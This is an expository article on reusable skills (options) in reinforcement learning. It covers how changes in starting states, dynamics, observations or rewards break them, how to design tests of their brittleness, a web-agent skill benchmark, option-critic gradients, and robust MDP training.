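# Learning reusable behaviours in reinforcement learning that survive changes in the environment

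## Options, skills and the changes that can break them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns from rewards how to act. In the basic form, the agent picks one small action at every time step, such as turning a joint by a degree or moving one cell to the left. An agent can also learn behaviours that last several steps, such as "go to the door", and choose among them as if each were a single action. These behaviours are called behavioural abstractions, and the agent can reuse them in later tasks. However, the next task often comes with a somewhat different environment. The floor may be more slippery, the door may be in another wall, or the camera may hang at another angle. A behaviour that nearly always worked in training may then fail most of the time, while the part of the agent that selects behaviours keeps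 selecting it.

### From single actions to options

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$. The transition function, also known as the dynamics, gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. A policy that picks a primitive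 action at every step is a flat policy.

Most work on longer behaviours builds on the option. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ holds the states in which the option may start. The intra-option policy $\pi$ selects actions while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta$ gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops on arriving there. For an option that opens a door, $I$ contains the states in which a door is present, $\pi$ selects the actions that reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and $\beta$ ends the option when the door is open. A primitive action also fits the definition, as an option that always lasts one step.

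An option's initiation set and termination condition can together limit it to certain states. Sutton and colleagues describe an option for docking a robot with its battery charger. The docking policy covers only the states in which the charger is in sight, and the option stops when the robot has docked or left those states. Many later methods do not limit options in this way. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) report in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, their overview of the field, that researchers often assume an option may start anywhere and stops after a fixed number of steps. The word "skill" covers these cases too, because it means any learned reusable behaviour. This includes behaviours that the agent selects by a latent code, a number or vector that a shared network takes as an extra input.

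A high-level policy chooses which option to run. In the usual arrangement, known as call-and-return, it picks an option whose initiation set contains the current state, and that option controls every action until it terminates. The high-level policy then picks again. A decision process in which each decision lasts a random amount of time, as here, is called a semi-Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that any MDP together with any fixed set of options, each run to termination, forms a semi-Markov decision process. This holds because, once the agent has started option $o$ in state $s$, the distribution of the total reward, the final state and the duration depends only on $s$ and $o$.

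The value of an option then follows the same logic as the value of an action, with the random duration $k$ built in:

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q(s_{t+k}, o') \right]$$

The first terms add up the reward collected while the option runs. The last term is the value of the best option available in the state where it ends, discounted over the $k$ steps it took. Suppose an option earns no reward while it runs and always ends in a state worth 1, half the time after five steps and half the time after ten. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is about 0.47. If it always took ten steps, its value would be about 0.35, although it would still succeed every time.

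To plan with this equation an agent needs a model of each option, which has a reward part and a state part:

$$Q(s,o) = r^{o}_{s} + \sum_{s'} p^{o}_{ss'} \max_{o'} Q(s',o'), \qquad p^{o}_{ss'} = \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{k} \Pr(o \text{ ends in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps})$$

Here $r^{o}_{s}$ is the expected discounted reward during the option, and $p^{o}_{ss'}$ combines where the option ends with how long it takes. Planning with options takes little computation because neither quantity includes the steps in between. But both depend on the dynamics under which they were measured. Sutton and colleagues prove that a plan made from options achieves its planned value if the option models are correct. In a changed MDP, the same options form a different semi-Markov process with different models, so the guarantee does not carry over to plans made from the old models.

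Under call-and-return, the agent also cannot change course in the middle of an option, which is a weakness even in an unchanged environment. One remedy is to interrupt an option whenever its value in the current state, $Q(s,o)$, falls below the value of choosing again. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never lowers the expected return. In a navigation example with seven landmarks, it cut the journey from 600 steps to 474, compared with 425 for the best flat policy. The proof assumes that the $Q$ values are correct for the current environment. After a change, an agent using outdated values may stay with a failing option or abandon one that still works.

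### Why agents learn options, and how

A flat policy can achieve anything that options can, and a restricted set of options may exclude the best behaviour. The reason to use options is that they can make learning faster, since a task of several hundred primitive steps may require only a handful of option-level decisions. Sutton and colleagues show the effect in a gridworld of four rooms joined by hallways, with two options per room, each leading to one of the room's two exits. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options produced a complete optimal policy after two sweeps over the states. After the same number of sweeps, planning with primitive actions had spread correct values only two cells out from the goal.

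Klissarov and colleagues also describe benefits for learning. An agent that commits to a coherent behaviour for many steps explores further than one that chooses at random at each step. It can also trace a good or bad outcome back to a few large decisions rather than hundreds of small ones. Its predictions improve because a model of a whole option predicts many steps ahead in one application, while a one-step model must be applied repeatedly and accumulates error. The agent can also reuse an option in a new task, and this is the benefit that changes in the environment are most likely to undermine.

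However, Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task with a flat agent, so it is worthwhile only if the agent uses the options many times. The case for reusing options also depends on how well they work in situations the agent has not encountered. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a pre-trained door-opening skill, which spares the agent from learning the motor control but may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, where a flexible low-level policy would have coped.

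Methods for learning options fall into a few families. End-to-end gradient methods, of which option-critic is the best known, train the option policies, the termination conditions and the high-level policy together to increase the task reward. Imitation methods such as Discovery of Deep Options fit a hierarchy of options to recorded expert behaviour. Methods for discovering diverse skills use no task reward. They draw a latent code at random and reward the agent when a second network can predict the code from the agent's behaviour.

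Clustering methods identify recurring fragments of behaviour. In *Accelerating Task Generalisation with Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies*, Cannon and Şimşek (2024) cut successful runs into short pieces, each a starting state and a few actions. They group similar pieces and turn the groups most likely to be useful in future tasks into options. They reject the other approaches partly because the resulting options may not be reusable. Option-critic tends to collapse, so that all options do the same thing or the agent always picks the same one, and nobody has established how options fitted to demonstrations perform in unseen tasks.

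### What can change, and which part of the option it breaks

An environment shift is a difference between the environment where an agent trains and the one where it has to perform. A common notation adds to the MDP a context $c$, a parameter that selects one version of the environment. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the context controls the starting states, the transition function and the rewards. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) adds to this list the function that turns a state into what the agent observes, and notes that most of the papers it tabulates vary the dynamics.

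In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) split one step of interaction into the mechanisms that generate it and arrive at nearly the same list. They add one mechanism, the implementation of the policy itself, which changes, for instance, when an engineer compresses the network to run on cheaper hardware. That is a change in the agent, so it isn't an environment shift as the term is used here.

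Wibowo and colleagues count a change as a shift only if one of the mechanisms has changed. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule are not a shift, even though they look different at every moment. If they start to move two cells per step, the dynamics have shifted. Wibowo and colleagues also insist that a method's robustness to one kind of shift is little evidence of its robustness to another, and they support this with experiments on flat agents. Options give a more specific reason to keep the kinds apart, because each kind damages a different part of the triple.

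The effect of a change in **starting states** depends on the option's initiation set. Suppose an option for leaving a room always began near the north wall in training, and the agent now begins near the south wall. If the initiation set is accurate, the option is unavailable and the high-level policy has one fewer choice. If the designer let the option start anywhere, it runs a policy in states where that policy had little or no training. Wibowo and colleagues count only changes to the state at the start of an episode. This restriction makes little practical difference to the second option in a sequence, because it starts wherever the first one ended. Any other shift that moves those end points also gives it unfamiliar starting states.

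A change in **dynamics** first affects the intra-option policy. In *Learning Robust Options*, Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018) give the example of a two-link robot arm that lifts a box. Changing the arm's length changes the transition function, so a policy trained with one arm may not lift the box with another. They note that factories periodically replace their robots with new ones whose specifications differ slightly. Sometimes the old policy still picks the best action, but that action works less often. In the driving-style gridworld of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), simulated inertia forces the agent to repeat its previous move with probability 0.3 at each step, so a late attempt to brake or turn may fail.

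In both cases the option's end point or duration changes, so the high-level policy's estimates are out of date. The termination condition can also fail. For example, a skill that runs for a fixed number of steps stops short of its target if each step now covers less ground.

A change in **observations** can damage all three parts of an option even though the world itself stays the same, because in practice the agent evaluates $I$, $\pi$ and $\beta$ on what it observes. If new lighting hides the open door from the camera, the door-opening option opens the door but doesn't stop. Such damage can be hard to detect. In an example constructed by Wibowo and colleagues, an agent that used to start on the left side 70% of the time now starts there 30% of the time, but its camera has also been mirrored, so it observes "left" as often as before. An option meant only for the left side would therefore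 start as often as usual, but always on the wrong side. None of the studies they selected for their survey tests a change in the observation mechanism, so there is little evidence about its effects.

Changes in **rewards** are the least disruptive. If the agent trained an option towards its own subgoal, such as reaching a hallway, a new task reward doesn't change where the option can start, how it acts, when it stops or where it ends. Only the reward part of its model and the high-level policy's values need revision. The existing options may still not suit the new task. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal in the four-room gridworld from a hallway to the middle of a room, the hallway options worked exactly as before, but they could not solve the task alone because they take the agent only to hallways. With the primitive actions added back, planning came close to the correct values everywhere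 by the fourth sweep. A new reward is more disruptive for an option that the agent learned from the task reward itself, because that option's policy was trained to maximise the old reward.

Researchers disagree on how to classify **layout**. Wibowo and colleagues count the arrangement of the scene at the start of an episode as part of the starting state. *Explore-Go* (2024) does the same for several environments in Procgen and Minigrid, two popular test suites of video games and gridworlds that generate new levels automatically. It treats the tasks in those environments as differing only in their starting state. Cannon and Şimşek, who also test on Procgen, describe their test tasks as having a new state space and new rewards but the same dynamics.

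The same event can fit all of these descriptions. If the state includes the whole map, the rule "a move into a wall leaves the agent in place" never changes, and a new map is a new starting state. If the state is only the agent's position, moving a wall changes $p(s' \mid s, a)$ in the cells beside it.

The second description, which treats a change of layout as a structured change of dynamics, is more useful for options because it shows where they fail. Most cells behave as before and a few behave entirely differently, whereas a more slippery floor makes movement slightly less reliable in every cell. If a wall blocks the target hallway of one of the hallway options in the four-room gridworld, the option's initiation set still includes every cell in the room. Its policy still leads to the old exit, where the agent pushes against the wall. The termination probability is zero everywhere inside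 the room, so the option keeps running until a series of slips happens to carry the agent out by the other exit. Under call-and-return, the high-level policy cannot interrupt the option, and its model of the option still predicts that the agent will reach the blocked exit.

A time limit would at least return control. The option's termination would then depend on how long it has been running as well as on the current state. Sutton and colleagues allow such options in their definition and call them semi-Markov options.

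### A corridor of twenty steps

A slightly more slippery floor can make a long option much less reliable. An option that walks down a corridor of 20 cells with a drop on either side fails if any single move slips. If each move succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the option succeeds with probability $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. If the floor gets a little worse and each move succeeds with probability 0.95, the option's success probability falls to $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. A drop of four percentage points per move has lowered the option's success rate by 46 points. For small changes, the proportional loss over the whole option is roughly the proportional loss per move multiplied by the number of moves, so long options, which are attractive to a planner because of their length, are also more fragile.

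Ascari and colleagues use the same kind of product to define an option's safety as the chance that every step is safe, averaged over the paths the option may take.

The example is deliberately harsh in that the agent cannot recover from any slip. In the four-room gridworld, a move goes in the intended direction only two times in three, so an option that failed at the first slip would complete a five-step walk only 13% of the time. The hallway options work there because their policies cover every cell in the room, so an agent that slips into a neighbouring cell can continue from there.

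If walls replace the drops, a slip only wastes a step, and the corridor option always reaches the far end. It takes 20.2 steps on average on the old floor and 21.1 on the new one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the change of floor reduces the value of arriving by about 8%, compared with more than half in the corridor with drops. How much a change in dynamics hurts an option therefore depends heavily on whether its policy selects suitable actions after an error, which depends on the states the agent visited in training.

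The high-level policy causes a further loss when it relies on outdated option values. Suppose the agent gets an undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the other side, and can also take a detour that succeeds 60% of the time on either floor. On the old floor, the corridor with the drops is the better choice because it succeeds 82% of the time. On the new floor, it succeeds only 36% of the time, so the detour is better. But a high-level policy trained before the change still uses a value of 0.82 for the corridor and sends the agent down it. The error comes from that outdated value, not from the rule of picking the option with the highest value.

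If the agent keeps learning, it corrects the estimate, but slowly, because the basic learning rule for option values makes one update per completed option and moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome. With a fraction of one eighth, which Sutton and colleagues used in most of their four-room experiments, the corridor's estimate falls below 0.60 on average after five attempts, about three of which end in the drop. They also describe intra-option methods, which update at every step rather than when the option ends. In their tests, these methods learned accurate option models considerably faster. If the high-level policy no longer learns, the agent keeps choosing the corridor.

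## Setting up a test for brittleness

The corridor example fixes every probability in advance, so the cause of the failures is clear. With a trained agent, an experimenter sees only that success fell after a change. The options may have become unreliable, or the high-level policy may be choosing badly among options that still work. The changed task may also be harder for any agent. A test has to tell these cases apart, and whether it can depends mostly on choices the experimenter makes before training.

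### Choices to make before training

Wibowo and colleagues give a protocol for testing agents when their environment changes. The experimenter states whether the agent keeps learning after the change, names the mechanism that changes, records its old and new settings, and runs the same agent without the change for comparison. The protocol is meant for agents in general, but it suits options with a few additions.

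The experimenter should fix the list of changes, and their sizes, before training. Otherwise it is easy to settle on changes that a favoured method happens to survive. Several sizes are better than one, because the success rate of a long option falls steeply as each move becomes less reliable. In the corridor with drops, the option succeeds 54% of the time when each move succeeds with probability 0.97, but only 12% of the time when that probability is 0.90. Testing at only one of these values would make the option look either tolerable or useless.

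Each test should then change one thing. RL-ViGen, a benchmark for agents that act from camera images, includes a test that replaces the robot arm used in training with arms of two other makes, so the arm's motion and appearance change together. In the comparison by Wibowo and colleagues, all seven methods lose between 75% and 84% of their return in this test, and it is impossible to tell from the scores which change caused the loss. Combined changes are still worth testing after the single ones, since real environments seldom change in only one respect.

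The test also needs whole environments that played no part in training. Researchers commonly repeat an experiment with several random seeds, which change the network's initial weights and the chance events during training. Ten seeds in one building show whether the agent learns reliably there, but not whether its door-opening option works in another building. To test that, the experimenter sets aside complete floor plans or friction settings and doesn't use them to train the agent or tune the learning method. The sample size is then the number of held-out environments, because even a thousand episodes in one new floor plan test the option only in that plan.

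Finally, the task must still be possible after the change. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) checked by hand that each task in *SkillShift-Bench*, a test of language-model agents that operate websites, had at least one working solution under every change. They revised or dropped the tasks that didn't.

### Three flat agents under separate changes

Wibowo and colleagues show in a gridworld why the changes need separate tests. They trained agents with three standard algorithms: DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the action probabilities directly. All three produce flat policies, so the results are not evidence about options. The 30-by-30 grid has ten obstacles and one target, and the agent sees only a small window around itself. Each run lasted 400 episodes. The environment changed after episode 250, and the agents kept learning afterwards.

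In the first test, the agent started on the right side of the grid rather than at the bottom. In the second, the obstacles, which had been stationary, moved one cell per step. The third changed the rewards, for example reducing the reward for reaching the target from 10 to 1. In the fourth, the content of the agent's window shifted by one cell in both directions. The fifth changed the agent's own implementation. The table gives average success rates over five runs, in per cent, for the 50 episodes before each change and the 150 after it.

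| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 95.8 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| After a change in starting states | 55.3 | 72.4 | 59.3 |
| After a change in dynamics | 80.4 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| After a change in rewards | 74.7 | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| After a change in observations | 44.0 | 55.6 | 75.6 |

DQN has the highest success rate of the three algorithms after the change in dynamics, and PPO has the lowest. After the change in observations, PPO has the highest and DQN the lowest, so an experimenter who ran only one of these tests would have recommended the wrong algorithm for the other. Wibowo and colleagues caution that results varied widely between runs and that several of the differences are small by comparison.

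The PPO result for observations also shows why the test needs a run without any change. Without one, the shifted window would have seemed harmless, because success rose from 73.3% to 75.6%. But PPO was still improving when the window shifted, and the PPO agents whose environment stayed the same did even better.

Because the agents continued to learn, the later averages mix the initial damage with the recovery. Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate damage separately, as the difference between the last result before the change and the first one after it. In the gridworld, however, they calculate success as a moving average over 50 episodes, so one new episode can shift it by at most two percentage points. The immediate effects they report lie between −2.0 and +0.4 points, and readers can learn almost nothing from them about how much each change harmed performance. A test of brittleness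 should stop all learning when the environment changes, run a few hundred episodes, and only then let the agent learn again.

### Success, cost and skill failures

A success rate alone is not enough to report. In the corridor with walls, a worse floor affects the number of steps but not the success rate. The success rate can also hold steady while skills fail more often, if the high-level policy retries them or finds a way round. The experimenter should therefore also report the number of steps, the number of skills started, and the share of those skills that fail to reach their subgoal. Without the number started, a high-level policy that has stopped using its skills would seem to have very reliable ones. If the environment has safety rules, the experimenter should count violations separately.

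Relative loss, a common measure for comparing agents, can mislead. Suppose that when the environment changes, an agent with options falls from 90% success to 60%, while a flat agent falls from 50% to 45%. The first loses a third of its success and the second a tenth, so the flat agent looks more robust, even though the agent with options still completes 15 more tasks in every hundred.

This happens with real agents too. The RL-ViGen results that Wibowo and colleagues compare include two methods, SRM and SGQN, for controlling a simulated robot hand from camera images. After a mild change of camera position, SRM's success rate fell from about 67% to 61% and SGQN's from about 89% to 73%. SGQN lost twice as large a share of its original success rate (18% against 9%), but it still succeeded more often. The starting figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published learning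 curves.

If an agent already fails almost every time, a harsher change to its environment can't lower its success rate much. On the same tasks, a method called CURL succeeded 0.5% of the time after a mild change of colours and 0.6% after a severe one, so comparing only those two results would show no loss. The same caution applies to percentage drops for robots that run several skills in a row.

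The success rate after the change is not sufficient by itself either. If one agent falls from 90% to 60% and another ends at 45%, someone choosing an agent for the changed environment needs to know the two final rates. Someone who expects further changes also needs to know about the first agent's 30-point drop. Reporting success rates before and after the change, with their variation between runs, gives both people the information they need.

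### Finding the level that failed

To find out which level failed, the experimenter can replace one level at a time. The design that follows is inferred from how options work, and neither Wibowo and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues describe it in full.

The agent finishes training with an old high-level policy and a set of old skills. In the changed environment, the experimenter trains a set of new skills, then trains a new high-level policy for each of the two sets. Each set needs its own policy because the value of choosing a skill depends on how that skill behaves. The experimenter then switches learning off and runs four pairings in the changed environment: each set of skills with the old policy, and each set with its own new policy.

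The corridor with drops shows how to interpret the results. After the floor changes, the old corridor skill succeeds 36% of the time and the detour 60%. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes of retraining the corridor skill on the new floor. Either the new skill succeeds 75% of the time, or it does no better than the old one.

| High-level policy | Skills | Success if the new corridor skill reaches 75% | Success if it stays at 36% |
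|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 36% | 36% |
| New | Old | 60% | 60% |
| Old | New | 75% | 36% |
| New | New | 75% | 60% |

With the old skills, a new high-level policy gains 24 points by taking the detour, which measures the harm from outdated option values. New skills under the old high-level policy gain 39 points in the first case but nothing in the second, where the floor is too slippery for any corridor policy. Replacing both levels in the first case gains 39 points rather than the sum of 63, because the agent has no use for the detour once the corridor works. The experimenter should therefore report all four results instead of assigning each level a share of the loss.

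An old high-level policy paired with new skills can fail for the trivial reason that the same code now selects a different behaviour. If the agent selects its skills by a latent code and learned them without a task reward, the third code may have produced "walk left" in the old set and "turn round" in the new one. To avoid this, the new skills have to pursue the same subgoals under the same codes. All newly trained parts should also get a stated and equal amount of experience, since a new high-level policy with too little experience may do worse than the old one for that reason alone.

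These pairings show which level failed, but not which part of the option. To find the part, the experimenter can run each old option alone from the states in its initiation set, in both environments, and record where it ends and after how many steps. If an option reaches the door but keeps running, its termination condition is faulty. If it never reaches the door, its policy is faulty or its initiation set includes states from which it can no longer succeed.

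The test also includes two flat policies for comparison. One, trained in the old environment, shows how much the change hurts an agent without options. The other, trained from scratch in the changed environment, gives an idea of how hard the task has become. If this second policy is well trained and still succeeds only 65% of the time, then an agent with options whose success rate falls to 60% may have been hurt mostly by the harder task, not by brittle options.

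### Exploration and the flat baseline

The flat baseline matters because agents with skills often learn tasks that flat agents fail to learn at all, and this advantage does not necessarily mean that the skills are good. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examines the source of the advantage using four simulated tasks. In these tasks, a four-legged robot walks through a maze or pushes blocks to reach a target or move a block to one. The hierarchical agents, in which a high-level policy gives a new instruction every ten steps, did well, while flat agents made hardly any progress in ten million training steps.

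Two of the benefits that Klissarov and colleagues describe, easier learning from fewer decisions and better exploration, could explain the difference. Nachum and colleagues first varied how long each high-level decision lasted, separately for learning and for exploration. For learning, decisions only had to last more than one step, and making them longer had no clear benefit. For exploration, longer decisions helped in three of the four tasks. But an agent that chose a new instruction at every step still made progress where flat agents had made almost none, so length alone could not explain the advantage.

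Nachum and colleagues then trained a "shadow agent", an ordinary flat agent that learns from the experience a hierarchical agent collects. If hierarchy made the learning itself much easier, the shadow agent should have fallen well behind. When its learning rule added up the rewards of several steps (three worked best), it did about as well as the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks, all but the plain maze. They also gave flat agents two exploration methods modelled on hierarchy, and these agents became competitive with the hierarchical ones.

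According to Nachum and colleagues, Jong and colleagues (2008) had reached a similar conclusion in gridworlds. Exploration was a key benefit of options, but it depended on specially designed options and a lot of prior knowledge about the task. Most of the remaining benefit came from experience replay, or learning repeatedly from stored experience, which works equally well without options.

Nachum and colleagues tested only one simulated robot and only skills of fixed length. They also specified in advance that the high-level policy would set its goals as relative positions of the robot. More importantly for brittleness, the explanation concerns learning in a single environment. Even if an agent learned its task faster because it explored better, its skills may transfer well or badly.

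The finding affects the choice of flat baseline. A flat agent that never learned the original task cannot be used to measure how a change affects a flat policy. The shadow agent is a better candidate because it learned from the same states as the agent with skills and, in three of the four tasks, reached about the same success. If the two perform differently after a change, different exploration is no longer an obvious explanation. Nachum and colleagues did not use the shadow agent this way, so its value as a baseline for transfer still needs to be tested.

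### Learned skills on changed websites

Chen and colleagues directly tested what happens to learned skills when the environment changes. Their agents are language models that operate websites through a browser, and the skills are programs and written workflows that the models produced earlier, not options learned by reinforcement learning.

The test has 355 tasks on private copies of three web systems: GitLab for software projects, Magento for running an online shop, and WordPress for publishing. Each method learned its skills on an old version of the site. Chen and colleagues then tested the method on both the old version and a new one, such as GitLab 16 in place of GitLab 12. For WordPress, they changed the visual theme but not the software. The task, the data, the functions needed and the scoring stayed equivalent across versions.

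The agents worked on both versions of the site under three conditions. The first was the clean site. The second, a perceptual change, altered fonts, spacing and the hidden labels a program uses to find a button. The third, an execution change, added a full-screen pop-up that blocked every click until the agent dismissed it. The perceptual change resembles a change in observations. The pop-up is closer to a change in dynamics, because the same click no longer has the same effect. A new site version combines a new layout with some change in both observations and dynamics.

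The four methods store skills in different forms. AWM keeps written workflows and adds them to the model's instructions. ASI turns successful runs into short Python programs. SkillWeaver writes browser functions while exploring a website on its own, and WALT converts the site's built-in functions into tools. Chen and colleagues ran each method with three language models from 2025: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

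Over both site versions, average success was 41.0% on the clean sites, 35.2% after the perceptual change and 18.7% with the pop-up. The average number of actions per task rose from 8.5 to 9.4 and then 12.0. The 41.0% is not a figure for an unchanged environment, because half of it comes from the new versions. Averaging the four methods' published rates for each condition separates the changes (success in per cent):

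| | Clean site | Perceptual change | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 46.4 | 41.1 | 22.0 |
| New version | 35.5 | 29.4 | 15.4 |

Applied separately, the perceptual change lowered success by 5 points, the new version by 11 and the pop-up by 24. The pop-up reduced success the most with all three language models, even though it appeared only once per task, the mild form of this test. When it reappeared on every page of the new Magento version, ASI's success fell from 16.7% to 7.9%.

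Chen and colleagues also looked at Magento tasks that ASI had solved before a change and failed after it. The agent used up all its steps in 26 of 29 such runs with the pop-up, 9 of 10 after the perceptual change, and only 6 of 13 on the new version, where other runs ended early with a wrong answer. In one of these, the agent had to add up the last five completed orders. It had taken five steps on the old version, but on the new one it took a single action and reported an outdated total. An option that starts in an unsuitable state can fail in a similar way.

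The test shows that stored procedures can become unreliable even when the task is the same and everything needed to complete it is still available. The numbers do not apply to learned options. A web skill is typically a short script, whereas an option's policy chooses an action in every state it encounters and may recover from a disturbance that stops a script. But a web agent has a language model that can read the pop-up and decide to close it, and a typical option has nothing comparable.

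It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from the skills. The average skill failure rate across three methods rose from 9.8% on the clean sites to 16.7% after the perceptual change and 27.6% with the pop-up. AWM is excluded because it has no skills that can fail in this sense. The average gives each method equal weight, although SkillWeaver made about five in six of all skill calls and rarely failed. Weighting the methods by their calls gives failure rates of roughly 3%, 6% and 11%, which still rise but are much lower. Chen and colleagues treat the measure as supplementary because it becomes unstable when agents seldom call a skill.

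ASI and WALT seldom called their skills. On the new site versions, ASI made 0.10 skill calls per task without the pop-up and 0.05 with it, so at most about 15% of tasks involved a skill call, counting runs both with and without the pop-up. The pop-up lowered ASI's success by 26 points, from 41.8% to 15.8%, so at least 11 of those points must come from tasks in which the agent called no skill. The pop-up also blocks ordinary clicks, and all four methods use skills, so the comparison lacks an agent without skills to serve as the equivalent of a flat baseline.

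Two further experiments provide part of the crossed comparison of levels. In the first, Chen and colleagues kept ASI's skills fixed and changed only how the agent selects its next action. The new selector has the language model propose two actions, checks on the current page whether each is possible, and then has the model compare them. Average success across the three web systems rose from 37.9% to 41.3%. The largest gain, from 26.7% to 33.2%, came on the old versions with the pop-up. But the selector also chooses among ordinary clicks, and the agent still called only 0.15 skills per task, so better use of skills can explain only part of the gain.

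The second experiment, on Magento alone, replaced the skills. ASI learned a new set on the new site version and used it with its original selector. With the pop-up, the new skills reached 14.9%, compared with 16.7% for the old skills with the original selector and 18.4% for the old skills with the new selector. After the perceptual change, the figures were 35.1%, 36.8% and 37.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that relearning the skills does not remove the need to adapt while the agent runs. They do not report a result for the relearned skills with the new selector. The percentages fit a set of 114 tasks, so the differences amount to one to four tasks, which is weak support for any ranking.

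## Training options for changed dynamics

If a designer can specify roughly how the dynamics may vary, the agent can train for the worst dynamics in that range, for the average, or for a compromise between the two. For example, the designer may know that the pole on a cart will be between half a metre and five metres long. Mankowitz and colleagues were the first to train options for the worst case. A year later, *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a compromise. Both methods adjust options by following a gradient, and option-critic is the simplest example of this approach.

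### Option-critic in a single environment

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) derives the gradients that option-critic follows. The designer specifies only the number of options, and every option can start in any state.

Suppose option $o$ is running and the agent arrives in state $s'$. The option continues with probability $1-\beta_o(s')$. Otherwise it stops and the high-level policy chooses again, which is worth $V(s')$ on average. The value of arriving in $s'$ with option $o$, and the value of the action $a$ that may lead there, are

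$$U(o,s') = (1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s'), \qquad Q_U(s,o,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, U(o,s') \,\big]$$

where the expectation is over the next state $s'$, which the agent reaches with the probabilities that the transition function gives.

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the intra-option policies and $\eta$ those of the termination conditions. Bacon and colleagues prove that the expected return changes with them as follows:

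$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{s,o} \mu(s,o) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_o(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q_U(s,o,a), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta} = -\sum_{s',o} \mu'(s',o)\, \frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \eta}\, \big(Q(s',o) - V(s')\big)$$

The weight $\mu(s,o)$ measures how often the agent is in state $s$ while running option $o$, with later visits discounted, and $\mu'$ does the same for arrivals. The gradient for $\theta$ favours actions with a high value, which includes rewards the agent collects later under other options. The gradient for $\eta$ depends on the value of continuing the option minus the value of choosing again. If these values are 0.5 and 0.7, the difference is −0.2, and the update makes the option more likely to stop in that state.

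The termination formula has a weakness when the high-level policy always picks the best option. $V(s')$ is then the highest of the option values, so the difference can never be positive. The updates can only raise the chance of stopping, and options may shrink to single actions. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) tries to prevent this and other forms of collapse with a different termination objective.

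Bacon and colleagues tested how quickly agents recover from a change in the four-room gridworld. The goal stayed in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes, then moved to a random cell in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic agent recovered faster than two flat agents, although the researchers had not specified the doorways as subgoals. However, the test changed the reward, not the dynamics, and the agent kept learning after the change.

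The gradients do not prepare an option for different dynamics. The training dynamics determine both the values $Q_U$ and the weights $\mu$, so states the agent rarely reaches in training have little effect on the options.

### Planning against the worst model in a set

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set. For each state and action, the set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every distribution over next states that the designer considers possible. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest return under the least favourable of them. Its values satisfy the robust Bellman equation, in which a minimum over the set replaces the ordinary expectation:

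$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \right]$$

This equation is as convenient as the ordinary one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the standard result that the action-value version of the equation has exactly one solution. The agent can find it by starting from any initial values and applying the equation repeatedly.

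Suppose each move in the corridor with drops may succeed with any probability between 0.95 and 0.99. The minimum uses 0.95 in every cell, which gives the corridor a 36% chance of success, so the agent takes the detour, which succeeds 60% of the time. This choice raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points if the floor has become slippery, but lowers it by 22 if the floor is as good as before.

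Most methods let the minimisation pick a different model for every state and action, an assumption known as rectangularity. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which makes agents robust after training, makes this assumption to keep the problem tractable. Rectangularity also adds some pessimism. A real pole has one length throughout an episode, but the minimisation may combine a long pole in one state with a short one in the next, so the resulting value can be lower than the value for any single pole in the set.

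The equation also requires the agent to know the transition probabilities. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, removed this requirement with an agent that only samples next states from a simulator. At each update, the agent takes the value of the sampled state and adds a penalty for the worst deviation inside a confidence region around the simulator's unknown probabilities. Roy and colleagues also show that ordinary learning algorithms, which ignore the mismatch, can learn policies arbitrarily worse than the best robust one.

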